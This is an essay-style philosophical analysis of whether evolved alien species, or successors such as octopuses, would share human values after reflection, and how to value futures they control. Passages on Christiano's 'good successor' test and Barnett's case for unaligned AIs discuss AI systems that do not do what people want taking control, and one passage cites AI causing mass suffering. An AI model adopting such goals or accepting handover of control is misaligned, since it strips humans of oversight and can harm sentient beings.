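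All 60 societies in the study consist of humans, who inherited much the same brain from the same ancestors. They therefore don't provide 60 separate tests of what intelligent beings value, and we can't conclude much from them about other species. Ruse and Wilson expect human cultures to converge because of this shared inheritance, but they still expect aliens to have a radically different ethics.

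The agreement could come from problems that every social species faces or from human nature in particular, and a study of humans alone can't separate these explanations. The mathematics behind the theory does extend to aliens, since help that is returned benefits the helper on any planet. Curry and colleagues' findings show that at least one intelligent species came to see solutions to these problems as morally good and not merely useful.

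The seven behaviours also leave out a lot. A species could approve of all seven and still care nothing for anyone outside its society. The study's instructions to coders list avenging a dead relative as helping family, and going to war to defend one's group as helping the group.

### Concern for strangers

Many humans care at least a little about people they will never meet, and about animals that could never repay them. Neither kin selection nor reciprocity explains this directly. Soares suggests that this care needed three things to occur together.

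Our ancestors were social, so their success depended on more than their close relatives. They couldn't work out exactly how much each act of kindness would benefit them, so selection gave them a rough and fairly general tendency to be kind, much as it gave warblers a tendency to feed any open mouth. Given enough time, selection would narrow our concern to those who are useful to us, because kindness that never benefits the giver is a disadvantage. But humans developed quickly, and they built cities and began to write about ethics before that could happen.

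Any of these conditions could be absent elsewhere. A species with better memories and quicker judgement might always have known who could repay it. Another might have spent ten million years as intelligent foragers before taking up farming, giving selection plenty of time to remove kindness toward strangers who would never repay it.

Soares's claim about time needs more support. Wilson estimated that even moderate selection could spread a single gene through most of a population in as few as ten generations, though complex new behaviour would take hundreds or thousands. Our ancestors lived as cooperative hunter-gatherers for about two million years, by Curry and colleagues' figure, which is roughly 80,000 generations. That seems long enough for selection to have made us much less kind. One answer is that people in small bands rarely met strangers, so being too kind to them was only a slight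 disadvantage. It became a serious one only when people began living among thousands of others, which happened recently. If this is right, whether a species has wide concern for others depends on when it starts to meet strangers in large numbers, as well as on how fast it develops.

Humans also have only limited concern of this kind. Wilson described people as valuing themselves most, their closest relatives slightly less, and most people in distant places hardly at all. He thought that caring much about remote generations took unusual education and reflection. So natural selection may have given even humans only a weak tendency toward such concern, which culture then strengthened. Whether reflection would strengthen it in another species is a separate question.

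Soares guesses that many aliens would be grudging trading partners who would kill us if we were weaker, and that fewer would be friendly. He says he is highly uncertain, and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident. But his three conditions make concern for strangers look more like a lucky by-product than something every civilisation needs.

### Which values are likely to recur?

Care for kin is the human value most likely to evolve in another species. Parental care has evolved many times on Earth, including in birds, fish, frogs and beetles, and a species that passes on a large body of knowledge probably has young who depend on adults for years. Which relatives its members care for could still vary a great deal. The worker bees Darwin described are devoted to their mother and sisters but kill their brothers.

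Fairness among partners is also likely wherever individuals can choose whom to work with. It is less likely in a hive-like species, where workers can't leave, or among Ruse's calculators, who would treat it only as a policy. Most civilisations probably need many members who have different skills and could take them elsewhere, so some sense of a fair share seems more likely than not. That sense may not extend to anyone without bargaining power.

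A civilisation also needs members who find things out. Octopuses, crows and apes all investigate unfamiliar objects, and their last common ancestor was probably a simple worm, so exploration seems to evolve fairly easily in clever animals. Successful species would plausibly want knowledge for its own sake. A species could in principle explore only for rewards, but if it investigated only what promised to be useful, it might never develop much science. The first people to study magnets, for example, had no idea that their work would lead to electric motors.

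Humour is harder to predict. Other apes make laughing sounds when they play, but we and they inherited the beginnings of laughter from a common ancestor rather than evolving them separately. Scientists disagree about what humour is for. It may signal that an attack is only play, bring a group closer together or advertise a quick mind, but aliens could do each of these without finding anything funny.

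Curiosity and dislike of repetition are different traits, and a species could have one without the other. Its scientists might love discoveries yet be content with the same meal and the same song every evening. Yudkowsky's argument that efficient agents stop exploring once they know what is best applies most clearly to stable surroundings. If food sources and dangers kept changing, animals that kept trying new things would do better, and they might come to enjoy novelty for its own sake. So whether an alien species gets bored may depend on accidents such as the climate its ancestors lived in.

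The values most likely to recur are therefore those that help a species build a civilisation, which may not be the ones that matter most to how good its future is. Yudkowsky considers the desire for novelty critical, but a civilisation could apparently do without it. Concern for strangers may matter even more, because members of a species with family love, fair dealing and science but without this concern would have little reason to care what happened to anyone except their relatives and partners.

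## Would reflection bring their values and ours together?

A species whose females lay 100,000 eggs might think no more about its dying hatchlings than we think about fallen acorns. But suppose its scientists discover that the hatchlings feel pain, and its philosophers point out that everyone already thinks pain is bad in adults. Some of them might conclude that the hatchlings' deaths had always been a catastrophe. Humans have changed their minds in similar ways. Most of us favour our own group to some degree, and many people who notice this in themselves decide it is a prejudice.

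We should compare the two species' idealised values, because their evolved differences in instinct may not survive reflection. Reflection could also make their values diverge. Both species might start out wanting health, energy and safety, and discover only once they had plenty of all three that they wanted them for different purposes.

The answer depends a lot on whether moral realism is true. *Moral realists* hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, even after reflection. *Antirealists* hold that good and bad depend in some way on the attitudes of beings who value things. If the realists are right, humans and octopuses might discover the same ethics, just as they would discover the same chemistry.

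### Reasons to expect agreement

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit defended the Convergence Claim, which is roughly that we would all have similar beliefs about what matters if we knew the relevant facts, used the same moral concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He thought this mattered a great deal, because if other people met these conditions and still disagreed deeply with us, we would have to explain why we trust our own moral intuitions more than theirs.

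An alien civilisation that met the conditions and saw nothing bad in agony would therefore be a problem for Parfit. He could say that something must have distorted the aliens' judgement. But if disagreeing with us is enough to show that a species' judgement is distorted, we can't use the Convergence Claim to predict what any real species would come to believe.

The philosopher Michael Smith reaches a similar conclusion from the concept of a reason. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that we have reason to do whatever we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made her desires as coherent as she can. Smith thinks that all fully rational agents would end up wanting the same things done in the same circumstances. When you tell someone there is a reason to rescue a drowning child, you mean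 a reason for anyone standing there, whatever their tastes. He admits that the agreement might not happen, in which case there would be no moral reasons at all. His evidence that it would comes only from humans, whose moral arguments have already produced a lot of agreement, for instance about slavery.

In 2012, the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer published an argument that applies more directly to aliens. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) summarises it as the claim that evolution undercuts egoistic values but not impartial ones. The impartial principle comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that one individual's good is no more important than another's from "the point of view of the universe". Natural selection should have worked against this belief, because an animal that cared about strangers as much as its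 own young would leave fewer descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that we know the principle through reason. Selection favoured reasoning because it helped our ancestors survive, and we can now use it to grasp truths that never helped anyone survive, such as those of advanced mathematics. Any species that can do advanced mathematics might then be able to recognise the principle too.

Another possible explanation of why people find impartiality convincing is that selection gave us, as Soares suggests, a rough kindness that was never limited to useful partners, and our liking for consistency led us to extend it to everyone equally. A species without that kindness might understand Sidgwick's reasoning but not find his conclusion convincing.

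The principle also does not specify what makes a life good. Creatures descended from something like termites could accept it, believe the best life is perfect obedience, and fill the galaxy with obedient workers whose interests they weighed with complete fairness.

### The Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues that realists can't give a good explanation of how evolved beings would come to know the moral truth.

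Like Ruse and Wilson, Street starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what we value. Nearly everyone thinks that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that being helped is a reason to help in return, while nobody thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Selection influenced our considered judgements indirectly, by shaping simpler tendencies that we share with other animals, which in turn shaped those judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, she suggests, men might often have felt that the situation called for killing another man's children, and the mothers might not have held it against them.

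A realist has to say whether this influence is related to the moral truth. Street thinks that both answers fail.

On the *first horn* of the dilemma, selection pushed our values in directions unrelated to the moral truth, as if we had set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. In that case, we might have reached the truth by luck, but most of our moral beliefs are probably false.

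Street argues that reflection may not correct the influence of natural selection on our values, because we can only test a value judgement against other value judgements. A woman who decides that her distrust of foreigners is unjustified relies on some other conviction, perhaps that suffering is bad whoever suffers. If selection distorted all her convictions, she is using one distorted conviction to judge another.

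On the *second horn*, there is a relation, because selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street calls this the *tracking account* and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. The competing hypothesis, the *adaptive link account*, is that moral judgements spread because they led our ancestors to behave in ways that left more descendants, whether or not the judgements were true. Parents who thought they should look after their children did so, and more of those children lived.

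Street thinks the adaptive link account is by far the better explanation. It is simpler, since it doesn't need independent moral truths. It is also clearer, because we know what happens to an animal that fails to notice a fire, but not what would happen to one that failed to notice an independent moral truth. Finally, it can explain our moral mistakes. If favouring one's own group is wrong, people everywhere can't be inclined to do it because they grasped a moral truth.

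De Lazari-Radek and Singer's position resembles an objection Street had already considered, that our grasp of moral truth is a by-product of some other ability, as our talent for astrophysics is. She replies that an ability as specialised as grasping moral truth is no more likely to arise by accident than a human eye. Her reply is less convincing against philosophers who rely only on general reasoning, not on a special moral sense. But they still have to show that a being could reason its way to impartial benevolence without starting from some value that evolution gave it.

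Other realists defend the tracking account itself. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes another common response, that Street's argument would also refute realism about reasons for belief. It is much harder to accept that what we have reason to *believe* depends on our attitudes. Street thinks her dilemma probably extends to such reasons, though she doesn't argue for this in her paper. The two cases may differ anyway, because ignoring evidence, such as signs of a nearby cliff, can get an animal killed.

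### How much does debunking undermine?

Street makes one of several *evolutionary debunking arguments*, which use the origins of our values to challenge our justification for holding them. Dale and Saad, who are interested in what values to give AI systems, explain the idea with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

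Some debunking arguments are *local*, like the one against egoism, and others are *global*, like Street's. Dale and Saad consider the global ones the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up the huge number of beliefs it would overturn. They also distinguish degrees of error. Our moral beliefs might be disastrously wrong, or they might be broadly reliable but rely on parochial categories that fit the truth only roughly.

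If our values are mildly mistaken and another species' values are mildly mistaken in a different way, each species might correct its own error and end up with values close to the other's. But if both are disastrously wrong and reflect only by comparing some of their errors with others, we have no reason to expect their values to converge.

Street concludes that we should give up realism. She suggests a *constructivist* view, on which what is valuable for someone depends on which of their values would survive being tested against the rest. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. Nobody thinks we were lucky to discover the correct table manners, because our attitudes determine what counts as good manners. Similarly, on this view, a different course of evolution would have produced different moral facts. Octopuses who reflected well could be right about what is valuable for octopuses without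 agreeing with us.

Constructivists can still expect some agreement. Two species that both began by caring for kin and returning favours could well share many values after reflection. They would be less likely to share concern for outsiders, because they might not both begin with it.

### Eccentrics and pebble-sorters

In a 2009 paper, Street discussed what she calls *ideally coherent eccentrics*, imaginary people who reason perfectly from values we find horrible or absurd. One is a fully consistent Caligula whose only aim is to make others suffer. Another, from Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows he will hate the agony when it comes.

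Parfit thought this man was obviously irrational. Street suspects we think so because we picture an ordinary human with a strange gap in his concerns. If we fill in the details until his attitudes fit together, he seems more like a visitor from another species, and it becomes harder to say what mistake he is making.

If Street is right that the eccentrics make no mistake, they show that coherence alone doesn't guarantee agreement, but not that evolution would produce anyone like them. Animals that wanted only to hurt each other would not raise many young, and animals that took no precautions for Tuesdays would be more likely to be hurt or killed on that day.

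Yudkowsky's fable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes a species whose passion is making pebble heaps of the correct size. The pebble-sorters can't say what makes a size correct, but the reader can work out that the correct sizes are prime numbers. They argue about large heaps, fight wars over them and believe that their civilisation has made moral progress.

Suppose a species that values prime-numbered heaps has admired heaps of 91 for centuries. Then a reformer lays one out as seven rows of thirteen, which shows that 91 isn't prime. They are appalled and scatter every heap of 91 they can find. Reflection has worked as it should, since they now know more and have corrected a real error by their own standard. Another thousand years of it would make them even better at recognising primes, but it hasn't brought their values any closer to ours.

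Some of the pebble-sorters in the fable assume that any sufficiently intelligent machine would build correct heaps. A human who assumes that any sufficiently intelligent alien would discover our ethics may be making the same mistake. But the fable doesn't prove that the pebble-sorters have no moral truth to discover. A moral realist will say that they have overlooked it, as people who studied only astrology would overlook most of physics.

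Real species are also unlikely to care about only one thing. A pebble-sorter who loved her daughter would sometimes have to choose between her daughter and a heap of pebbles, and we could discuss that choice with her. The more values a species has, the more it can weigh when it reflects, and the more likely it is that some of those values are familiar to us.

### Would the two species really disagree?

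When a pebble-sorter calls a heap of eight "bad" and we say there is nothing bad about it, perhaps neither of us is mistaken, because her word may just mean "not prime". This is roughly Yudkowsky's view. He thinks the pebble-sorters know what they are talking about, and that they aren't talking about what is good.

In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment that bears on this question. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. The inhabitants call this liquid "water". Most philosophers think that if we say water is H₂O and they say it isn't, we are talking about different substances and so don't disagree.

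On *Moral Twin Earth*, people use the words "good" and "right" as we do, to decide how to act and to praise or criticise one another. But suppose that what we call right ultimately depends on an act's consequences, while what they call right depends on duties that hold whatever the consequences. They differ from us in this way because they feel guilt more readily and sympathy less. If "right" worked like "water", we and they would be talking about different things. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly wrong, because we would say that we disagreed with the Twin Earthlings about morality and would start arguing with them.

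They argue against the view that "good" refers to whatever natural property guides our use of the word. Street makes a related point about two communities that identify the good with different natural facts. If each community's attitudes fix what its own word refers to, neither can accuse the other of error, and Street doesn't count such a view as genuine realism.

Horgan and Timmons seem right about the Twin Earthlings, who are much like us. The pebble-sorters are a harder case. We recognise their word as a moral one only because it guides everything they do, and that may be enough. We and the pebble-sorters have to decide what to do with the same galaxy, and our plans for it conflict even if our sentences don't contradict each other.

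But a clash of plans doesn't mean that one side is correct. Two people who want to spend the same money on different things have a real dispute, and there may be no fact to settle it. So Moral Twin Earth gives us reason to say we would disagree with another species, but it doesn't show that either species could discover it was wrong.

### Is pain the exception?

Realists often point to pain as something whose badness any creature could discover. It is hard to imagine being in agony without noticing it, and perhaps equally hard to imagine not noticing that it is bad. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a view they call *meta-ethical hedonism*. It says that goodness is a property of experiences, that we are directly aware of it, and that this awareness makes us more likely to believe the experience is good. If the same is true of badness, every species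 that can suffer has access to the same moral evidence. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the view has some merit but that nobody should be confident in it.

Street replies that it depends on what we mean by pain. We might mean a kind of sensation that a creature could in principle enjoy. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If a better drug made a patient like the sensation, it would be odd to insist that it still gave him a reason to stop it. Evolution also explains why animals dislike the sensations that come with broken bones, without assuming that those sensations are bad in themselves.

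Alternatively, "pain" might mean a sensation that the creature having it feels driven to stop. Pain in this sense is always bad for that creature, but partly because the creature minds it, so its badness depends on the creature's attitude.

Realists such as Parfit can accept this. They need only claim that the badness of pain doesn't depend on what the sufferer *judges* about it, and minding a pain while you feel it is different from judging that it is bad. This dispute hardly matters for comparing species, since both sides can agree that a creature in pain has a reason to want it to stop. Two species that could suffer would agree on that much before any philosophical reflection.

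They might not agree with us about other creatures' pain. Street discusses only whether pain is bad for the one who feels it, because she thinks realism about everyone else's reasons is harder to defend. The philosophers of the egg-laying species could consistently accept that each hatchling has a reason to avoid its own pain but deny that this gives adults a reason to help. To change their minds, we would need something like Sidgwick's principle. Agreement about pain therefore leads to agreement about how to treat others only if reflection also leads to impartiality.

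### Would the truth move them?

Even if there is a moral truth and another species discovers it, the discovery might not affect what the species does. A post in Buhler's *What values will control the Future?* (2023) is titled "What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference to what will happen". One reason to think so is that a civilisation that ignores the truth about cruelty may suffer no consequences, whereas engineers who ignore the truth about gravity will build bridges that fall down. Moral truths can change the future only through beings who believe them and act on them, so we need to predict what those beings will believe and want.

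Stated that strongly, the claim holds only if true moral beliefs are no easier to argue for than false ones. If they are easier, the truth makes some difference, because good arguments sometimes persuade people. But a persuaded species might still not act on its beliefs. Philosophers called *internalists* hold that anyone who really believes stealing is wrong is at least somewhat averse to stealing, while *externalists* hold that a person could believe it and not care. If the externalists are right, aliens could reach entirely correct moral beliefs and have no motivation to act on them.

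Internalism doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if moral beliefs force you to care, you have a motive to avoid acquiring them. They suggest this may be why people dislike being lectured about how much they should give to charity. They expect the true morality, if there is one, to strike most people as very weird, which would strengthen the temptation to avoid it.

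People also don't usually defer to what they would think after reflection. In another of their examples, you might suspect that after many years of ethical thought you would see no justification for spending money on your partner's birthday when others need it more, but you would probably buy the present anyway. Similarly, an octopus might not start caring about hatchlings just because a philosopher told her that she would after reflection.

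### How much agreement should we expect?

*Convergence and Compromise* argues that most people with power are unlikely to come to hold the correct moral view and be moved by it, even if no disaster or early mistake gets in the way. The reasons apply at least as well to two species as to one.

People already agree about a great deal, but much of that agreement concerns instrumental values such as health and wealth, and some of it comes from pressure. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Nobody has reflected for very long either, and people's values may diverge as they reflect more. Two people who walk ten metres from the same place in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart.

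If antirealism is true, there are also many questions with no correct answer for reflection to find. Even if a human and an octopus both became classical utilitarians, they could disagree about which pleasure is best, like Carlsmith's factions. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the choice would include a vast range of experiences no human has had, and that any two utilitarians would have to agree on what kinds of brain or machine produce the best ones most efficiently.

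The essay suggests modelling reflection as a random walk, in which views drift from their starting points in no particular direction. To extend the model to two species, suppose that two humans' values start 1 unit apart, while a human's and an octopus's start 10 units apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 100. On average, random drift adds the same amount to the squared distance between any two individuals, wherever they started. If long reflection adds 10,000, the typical distance becomes about 100.0 between the humans and about 100.5 between the human and the octopus. The two humans end up almost as far from each other as the human is from the octopus, because all their values have drifted apart.

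If good arguments instead lead everyone to the same conclusions, the gap disappears. It still matters only if reflection leaves each species near where it started. Many people seem to assume something like this when they expect humans to agree with one another after reflection but not with aliens. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this middle position less plausible than the alternatives. They argue that shared human preferences are too weak to bring different humans to exactly the same view, and that something about the world itself would have to do it, such as better arguments for the truth or a value present in experiences, which would presumably bring aliens to that view too.

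They may dismiss the middle position too quickly. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the possible value, which is a demanding standard. Humans could fall far short of it and still all want a future with friendship and without torture, if our shared emotions limit how far our values drift as we reflect. An octopus civilisation might not share even those preferences.

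### Agreement by bargaining

Groups that never come to share values can still make deals. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a society in which most people want an ordinary sort of utopia and a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Two groups can also use the same resources for both their aims. A group that cared only about bliss and another that cared only about wisdom could create people who were both blissful and wise. Humans and the pebble-sorters could perhaps agree to create a civilisation of happy people who built many prime heaps.

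Similar values don't always make bargaining easier. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god have less to offer each other than either has to offer a group that cares mainly about wilderness.

Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. Suppose 1% of all resources goes to carrying out the worst possible threats, and the rest to the best possible things. The future keeps 98% of the value it could have had if bad things count as much as good ones, but it is worse than nothing if they count a hundred times as much.

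After working through these arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the value we should expect from a surviving humanity. In an earlier book he put it below 1% of what it could be, and he now puts it between 5% and 10%.

If humans are extinct, we can't bargain with anyone. Trade could still improve an octopus future from our point of view if a minority of octopuses shared some of our values and had something the majority wanted. Aliens who exist at the same time as us could bargain with us directly if we could reach or at least influence each other.

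Nick Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* considers whether there could be an agreement, or something like one, on a much larger scale. A *cosmic host* is a being or group of beings powerful enough for its preferences to dominate the cosmos. Its members might be natural, such as advanced beings that evolved in this universe or another, or supernatural, according to Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host*. Bostrom also includes superintelligent AI systems that humans might build. If such a host exists, its preferences might amount to norms that newer civilisations ought to follow. Humans and octopuses could then obey the same rules, out of respect or prudence, even if they never valued the same things.

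*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post from March 2026, asks whether the cosmic host idea is mostly unfalsifiable. It identifies several assumptions that need better support, including that aliens are rational and want to expand, and that alien minds and advanced AI systems would come to think in similar ways. The second assumption is especially important here because if civilisations could settle on common norms only because they already thought alike, we couldn't use the cosmic host as evidence that they would.

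Even if the norms exist, they may not cover what we care about most. Rules that powerful civilisations agree on would probably protect beings who can offer something or do damage, and hatchlings can't do either. A species could keep all its agreements with other civilisations and still let billions of its young die in pain.

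## What happens when shared values and welfare come apart?

Octopuses that ruled the universe might be happy and love music and science as much as we do, yet leave billions of hatchlings to die in pain. A species could also feel nothing and still run the universe kindly. We cannot judge either future by asking only about the rulers' welfare or only about their values.

Soares has guessed how common the possible combinations are among aliens. He divides evolved species into conscious and unconscious ones, and then divides them again by their goals. He calls some of them *brethren*, because he thinks we would be glad on reflection that such creatures existed and were busy with their own affairs, however odd. The others are close to paperclip maximisers. His guess, from the most common kind to the least, is:

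1. unconscious brethren
2. unconscious maximisers
3. conscious brethren
4. conscious maximisers

Soares thinks brethren far outnumber maximisers, though he wouldn't be surprised to be wrong. His ranking depends heavily on his doubts about alien sentience. Unconscious brethren count as both unconscious species and brethren, so subtracting them from both totals leaves unconscious maximisers to compare with conscious brethren. The maximisers can be more numerous only if unconscious species outnumber brethren. If most species that build civilisations are conscious, and most are also brethren, then conscious brethren move up the ranking and are probably the most common kind.

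### Patients and successors

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, discussed AI systems that don't try to do what people want. He distinguished between whether such a system is a moral patient, for instance because it can suffer, and whether it has preferences that we would be glad to see satisfied. He thinks the two are related only in a complex and subtle way, and that for the long-run future we should care mostly about whether it has such preferences. The same distinction applies to anything else that might take over from us.

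He worries that compassionate people will slip from arguing that we should care about an AI system's welfare into arguing that we should welcome whatever it decides to do. Nobody thinks a hungry toddler's strong claim to be fed gives the child any claim to manage the family's savings.

Christiano calls an AI system a *good successor* if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an AI system that does what we want and a 10% chance of extinction. We can apply the same test to octopuses. If an empty universe is worth 0 and a good human future is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so an octopus future must be worth more than 0.9 to pass. An octopus future worth 0.5 would fail, though it would be vastly better than an empty universe. Christiano also cares about fairness between civilisations, which this calculation leaves out.

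He is more hopeful about successors that come from the same sort of process as we do. He imagines a civilisation that evolved in a computer simulation, on planets 10% smaller than real ones, and doubts that the size difference matters much morally. But other details of natural history are harder to dismiss. For example, whether a species' young stay with their parents for years or drift off among the plankton could determine whom the species cares about.

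One reader of his essay suggested asking whether you could imagine wanting what the successor wants if you changed only inessential facts about yourself. An opera lover can probably imagine being moved by patterns of pressure in deep water. Wanting to eat your own children is much harder to imagine without changing something essential. The reader admitted having no good account of which facts are essential, and two people who disagree about octopuses will probably disagree about that too.

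Another reader thought work on consciousness would be the most useful, because it would help us estimate how much good and bad experience different futures contain. Christiano answered that an AI system's preferences seem "way more important than its experience". Even if the system wanted to make objects that turned out to be conscious and to have valuable experiences, he wouldn't expect a morally significant amount of valuable experience, because nobody would be trying to produce it. A farmer who keeps sheep for wool will have some contented sheep, but someone who wanted contentment for its own sake could produce far more of it on the same land.

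This is a good reason to expect much less valuable experience than there could be. But experience that nobody aims at may still matter, especially when it is bad. Hardly any farmers want hens to suffer, but a great many hens suffer in cages because cages are cheap.

### A model of who gets the resources

How much a species' own welfare matters depends on how much of the universe it spends on itself. A simple model makes this clearer, though its numbers are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. Let *s* be the share of resources that the species in control spends on its own lives, and let *w* be the welfare it gets from each unit of them. Let *v* be the worth per unit of everything else, such as its monuments, its farm animals and any minds it builds. Then

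Value = *s* × *w* + (1 − *s*) × *v*

A value of 1 means that resources do as much good, on average, as they would in a good human future.

Suppose a species of joyful pebble-heapers spends 1% of its resources on its own lives and the rest on heaps. If the heaps are worth nothing, then *s* is 0.01, *w* is 1 and *v* is 0, so the species' future is worth 0.01. If animals carry the stones and suffer a little, so that *v* is −0.02, the total becomes 0.01 − 0.0198, slightly below zero, even though the pebble-heapers still have wonderful lives. Rulers who feel nothing have a *w* of 0, but if they use the other 99% half as well as we would, with *v* at 0.5, their future is worth about 0.5.

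| | *s* = 0.01 | *s* = 1/3 | *s* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joyful rulers, worthless heaps (*w* = 1, *v* = 0) | 0.010 | 0.333 | 0.950 |
| Joyful rulers, slightly harmful heaps (*w* = 1, *v* = −0.02) | −0.010 | 0.320 | 0.949 |
| Unfeeling rulers, good projects (*w* = 0, *v* = 0.5) | 0.495 | 0.333 | 0.025 |

The result reverses when a species spends nearly everything on itself. If the share it spends on itself, *s*, is 0.95, the joyful heapers achieve almost the full value of a human future, while the unfeeling rulers have only a twentieth of their resources left for good projects. If the heaps are merely worthless, the two futures are equally good when *s* is one third.

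### Which share should we expect?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, thinks that what agents consume for themselves will matter a great deal. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he argues that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to think AI systems with their own goals would make a worse future than humans would. He imagines conscious paperclip maximisers who get satisfaction from making paperclips. A person's desire for a luxury watch seems to him hardly more worthy in itself than a desire for paperclips, but satisfying either can make somebody's life better.

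Barnett also expects humans with abundant resources to spend them mainly on comfort, happiness and wealth for themselves and their families. Few humans are total utilitarians. He says that when people do create other conscious beings, they most often do it to use them, as when they raise animals for meat.

One of his critics argued that resources can produce enormously more value when people use them specifically to create valuable lives than when they use them to please themselves. Ten billion people would be a tiny population for a galaxy, however rich they were. In the model's terms, the critic thinks *w* is very small for ordinary consumption. If *w* were 0.001, a species that spent everything on itself would achieve only a thousandth of the possible value.

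Barnett replied that an agent's happiness is worth just as much if the agent produced it for selfish reasons. He is right, but this doesn't answer the point about the number of lives. A selfish agent may have no reason to create anyone else, and most of the value might have come from those other lives.

The same critic pointed out that if Barnett is right about how resources get used, enormous amounts of value go to waste whoever is in control. So Barnett's view could make an octopus future and a typical human future seem closer in value by lowering our opinion of the human one.

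A different commenter suggested that much of a civilisation's experience might occur at work, because production enables more production while consumption only uses up resources. The commenter doubted that very intelligent minds would need much pain, but thought that fear and stress could still be useful to them. If so, a rich civilisation could have a low *w* even if life at home were pleasant.

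Evolved creatures have limited appetites, which is a reason to expect a small *s*. A billion octopuses, for example, would need only a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources to feed themselves. But natural selection favours lineages that multiply, and a species that kept multiplying until it filled the available space would spend nearly everything on keeping its members alive. Its *s* would then be close to 1, while crowding might push *w* towards zero. Both would probably be high only if the species limited its breeding and chose to spend its wealth on good lives.

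Christiano's argument is also weaker if nobody controls the future. A reader of his essay suggested that competition and evolution might determine it instead, among creatures whose preferences are messy and inconsistent but whose experiences are still valuable. These creatures wouldn't be optimising for good experience, but they wouldn't be turning whole galaxies into something else either.

### Going through the cases

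The best of the four cases is a species that feels and has values like ours, but the futures of species that fit this description could differ greatly in value. A species with family love, fair dealing and curiosity might use its resources much as we would hope to, and its future would then be good. It might also enjoy its music and science while treating every weaker creature as a tool, in which case its future could be worse than nothing.

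A sentient species with worthless goals may do better if it loves an activity than if it loves an outcome. Pebble-heapers who want heaps to exist will build machines to make them, and most of their galaxy will consist of stones and machinery. If they love making heaps instead, they will want to keep making them by hand. They would then need only a limited number of stones, and their civilisation might be quite a good one, full of absorbed and skilful people. Someone who saw only the heaps might not be able to tell which kind of species had built them.

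Species with goals like ours but no feelings are the hardest to judge, and Soares thinks they are the most common. He finds it plausible that we would strongly prefer a universe of evolved creatures leading their lives to an empty one, even if none of them were conscious. He imagines meeting a race of crystals that have no feelings but have a wildly strange culture and make fascinating conversation. But he also says that much of the value of alien civilisations might come from their dealings with ours, which would be impossible if humans were extinct.

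A reader of *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, the 2022 essay in which Soares gives his ranking, imagined that an unconscious alien would find it weird and meaningless that humans care so much about one very specific arrangement of self-reflection. The reader may be right, but that doesn't give us a reason to stop caring, since someone who had never felt pain might find painkillers equally pointless.

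If welfare requires feeling and only welfare matters, the value of a future shaped by these species depends on whether they would create or protect beings who feel. The model's figure of 0.5 is based on the assumption that they would. Natural selection could hardly make a species care about feelings that none of its ancestors had. But it could make them care whether their young, and perhaps other animals, were healthy and free to move about, and healthy animals tend to suffer less. So unfeeling rulers might protect the welfare of others without knowing what welfare is. They might equally preserve a wilderness full of starving animals because they admired its complexity.

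Unfeeling creatures with worthless goals would usually leave a future worth about nothing, but they could make it worse than nothing by causing suffering. A commenter under Christiano's essay quoted a paper on how a powerful AI system might cause suffering on a huge scale. According to the paper, pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. A system that needed workers could therefore give them pain to guide their behaviour, if its goals didn't rule this out. Creatures who wanted only to turn matter into eggs might do the same, or might breed animals that already felt pain.

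### Those without a say

The adult Baby-Eaters of *Three Worlds Collide* think it is right to eat most of their own young, who are conscious and suffer as they die.

Such a civilisation could be bad overall even if visitors who spoke only to its adults would report that it was flourishing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adult lives for 80 years, each worth 1, and eats 100 infants, each of which takes a month to die. This comes to about 8.3 years of agony for every adult life. If a year of agony is as bad as ten ordinary years are good, the infants' suffering subtracts about 83 and the adult's life adds 80, for a net loss of about 3.

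The Super Happy People propose a compromise in which the Baby-Eaters would keep eating infants, but only infants that can't yet feel. This would end nearly all the suffering and could preserve most of the Baby-Eaters' way of life. So we might be happy with another species' future even if it shared only a few of our values, as long as those values protected individuals who can't protect themselves.

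In a similar example from Soares, powerful ant-people are about to wipe out the Fuzzies, small creatures who haven't yet developed advanced technology. He thinks humans should bargain with the ant-people on the Fuzzies' behalf. If humans were extinct, the Fuzzies would survive only if someone else protected them or the ant-people changed their minds.

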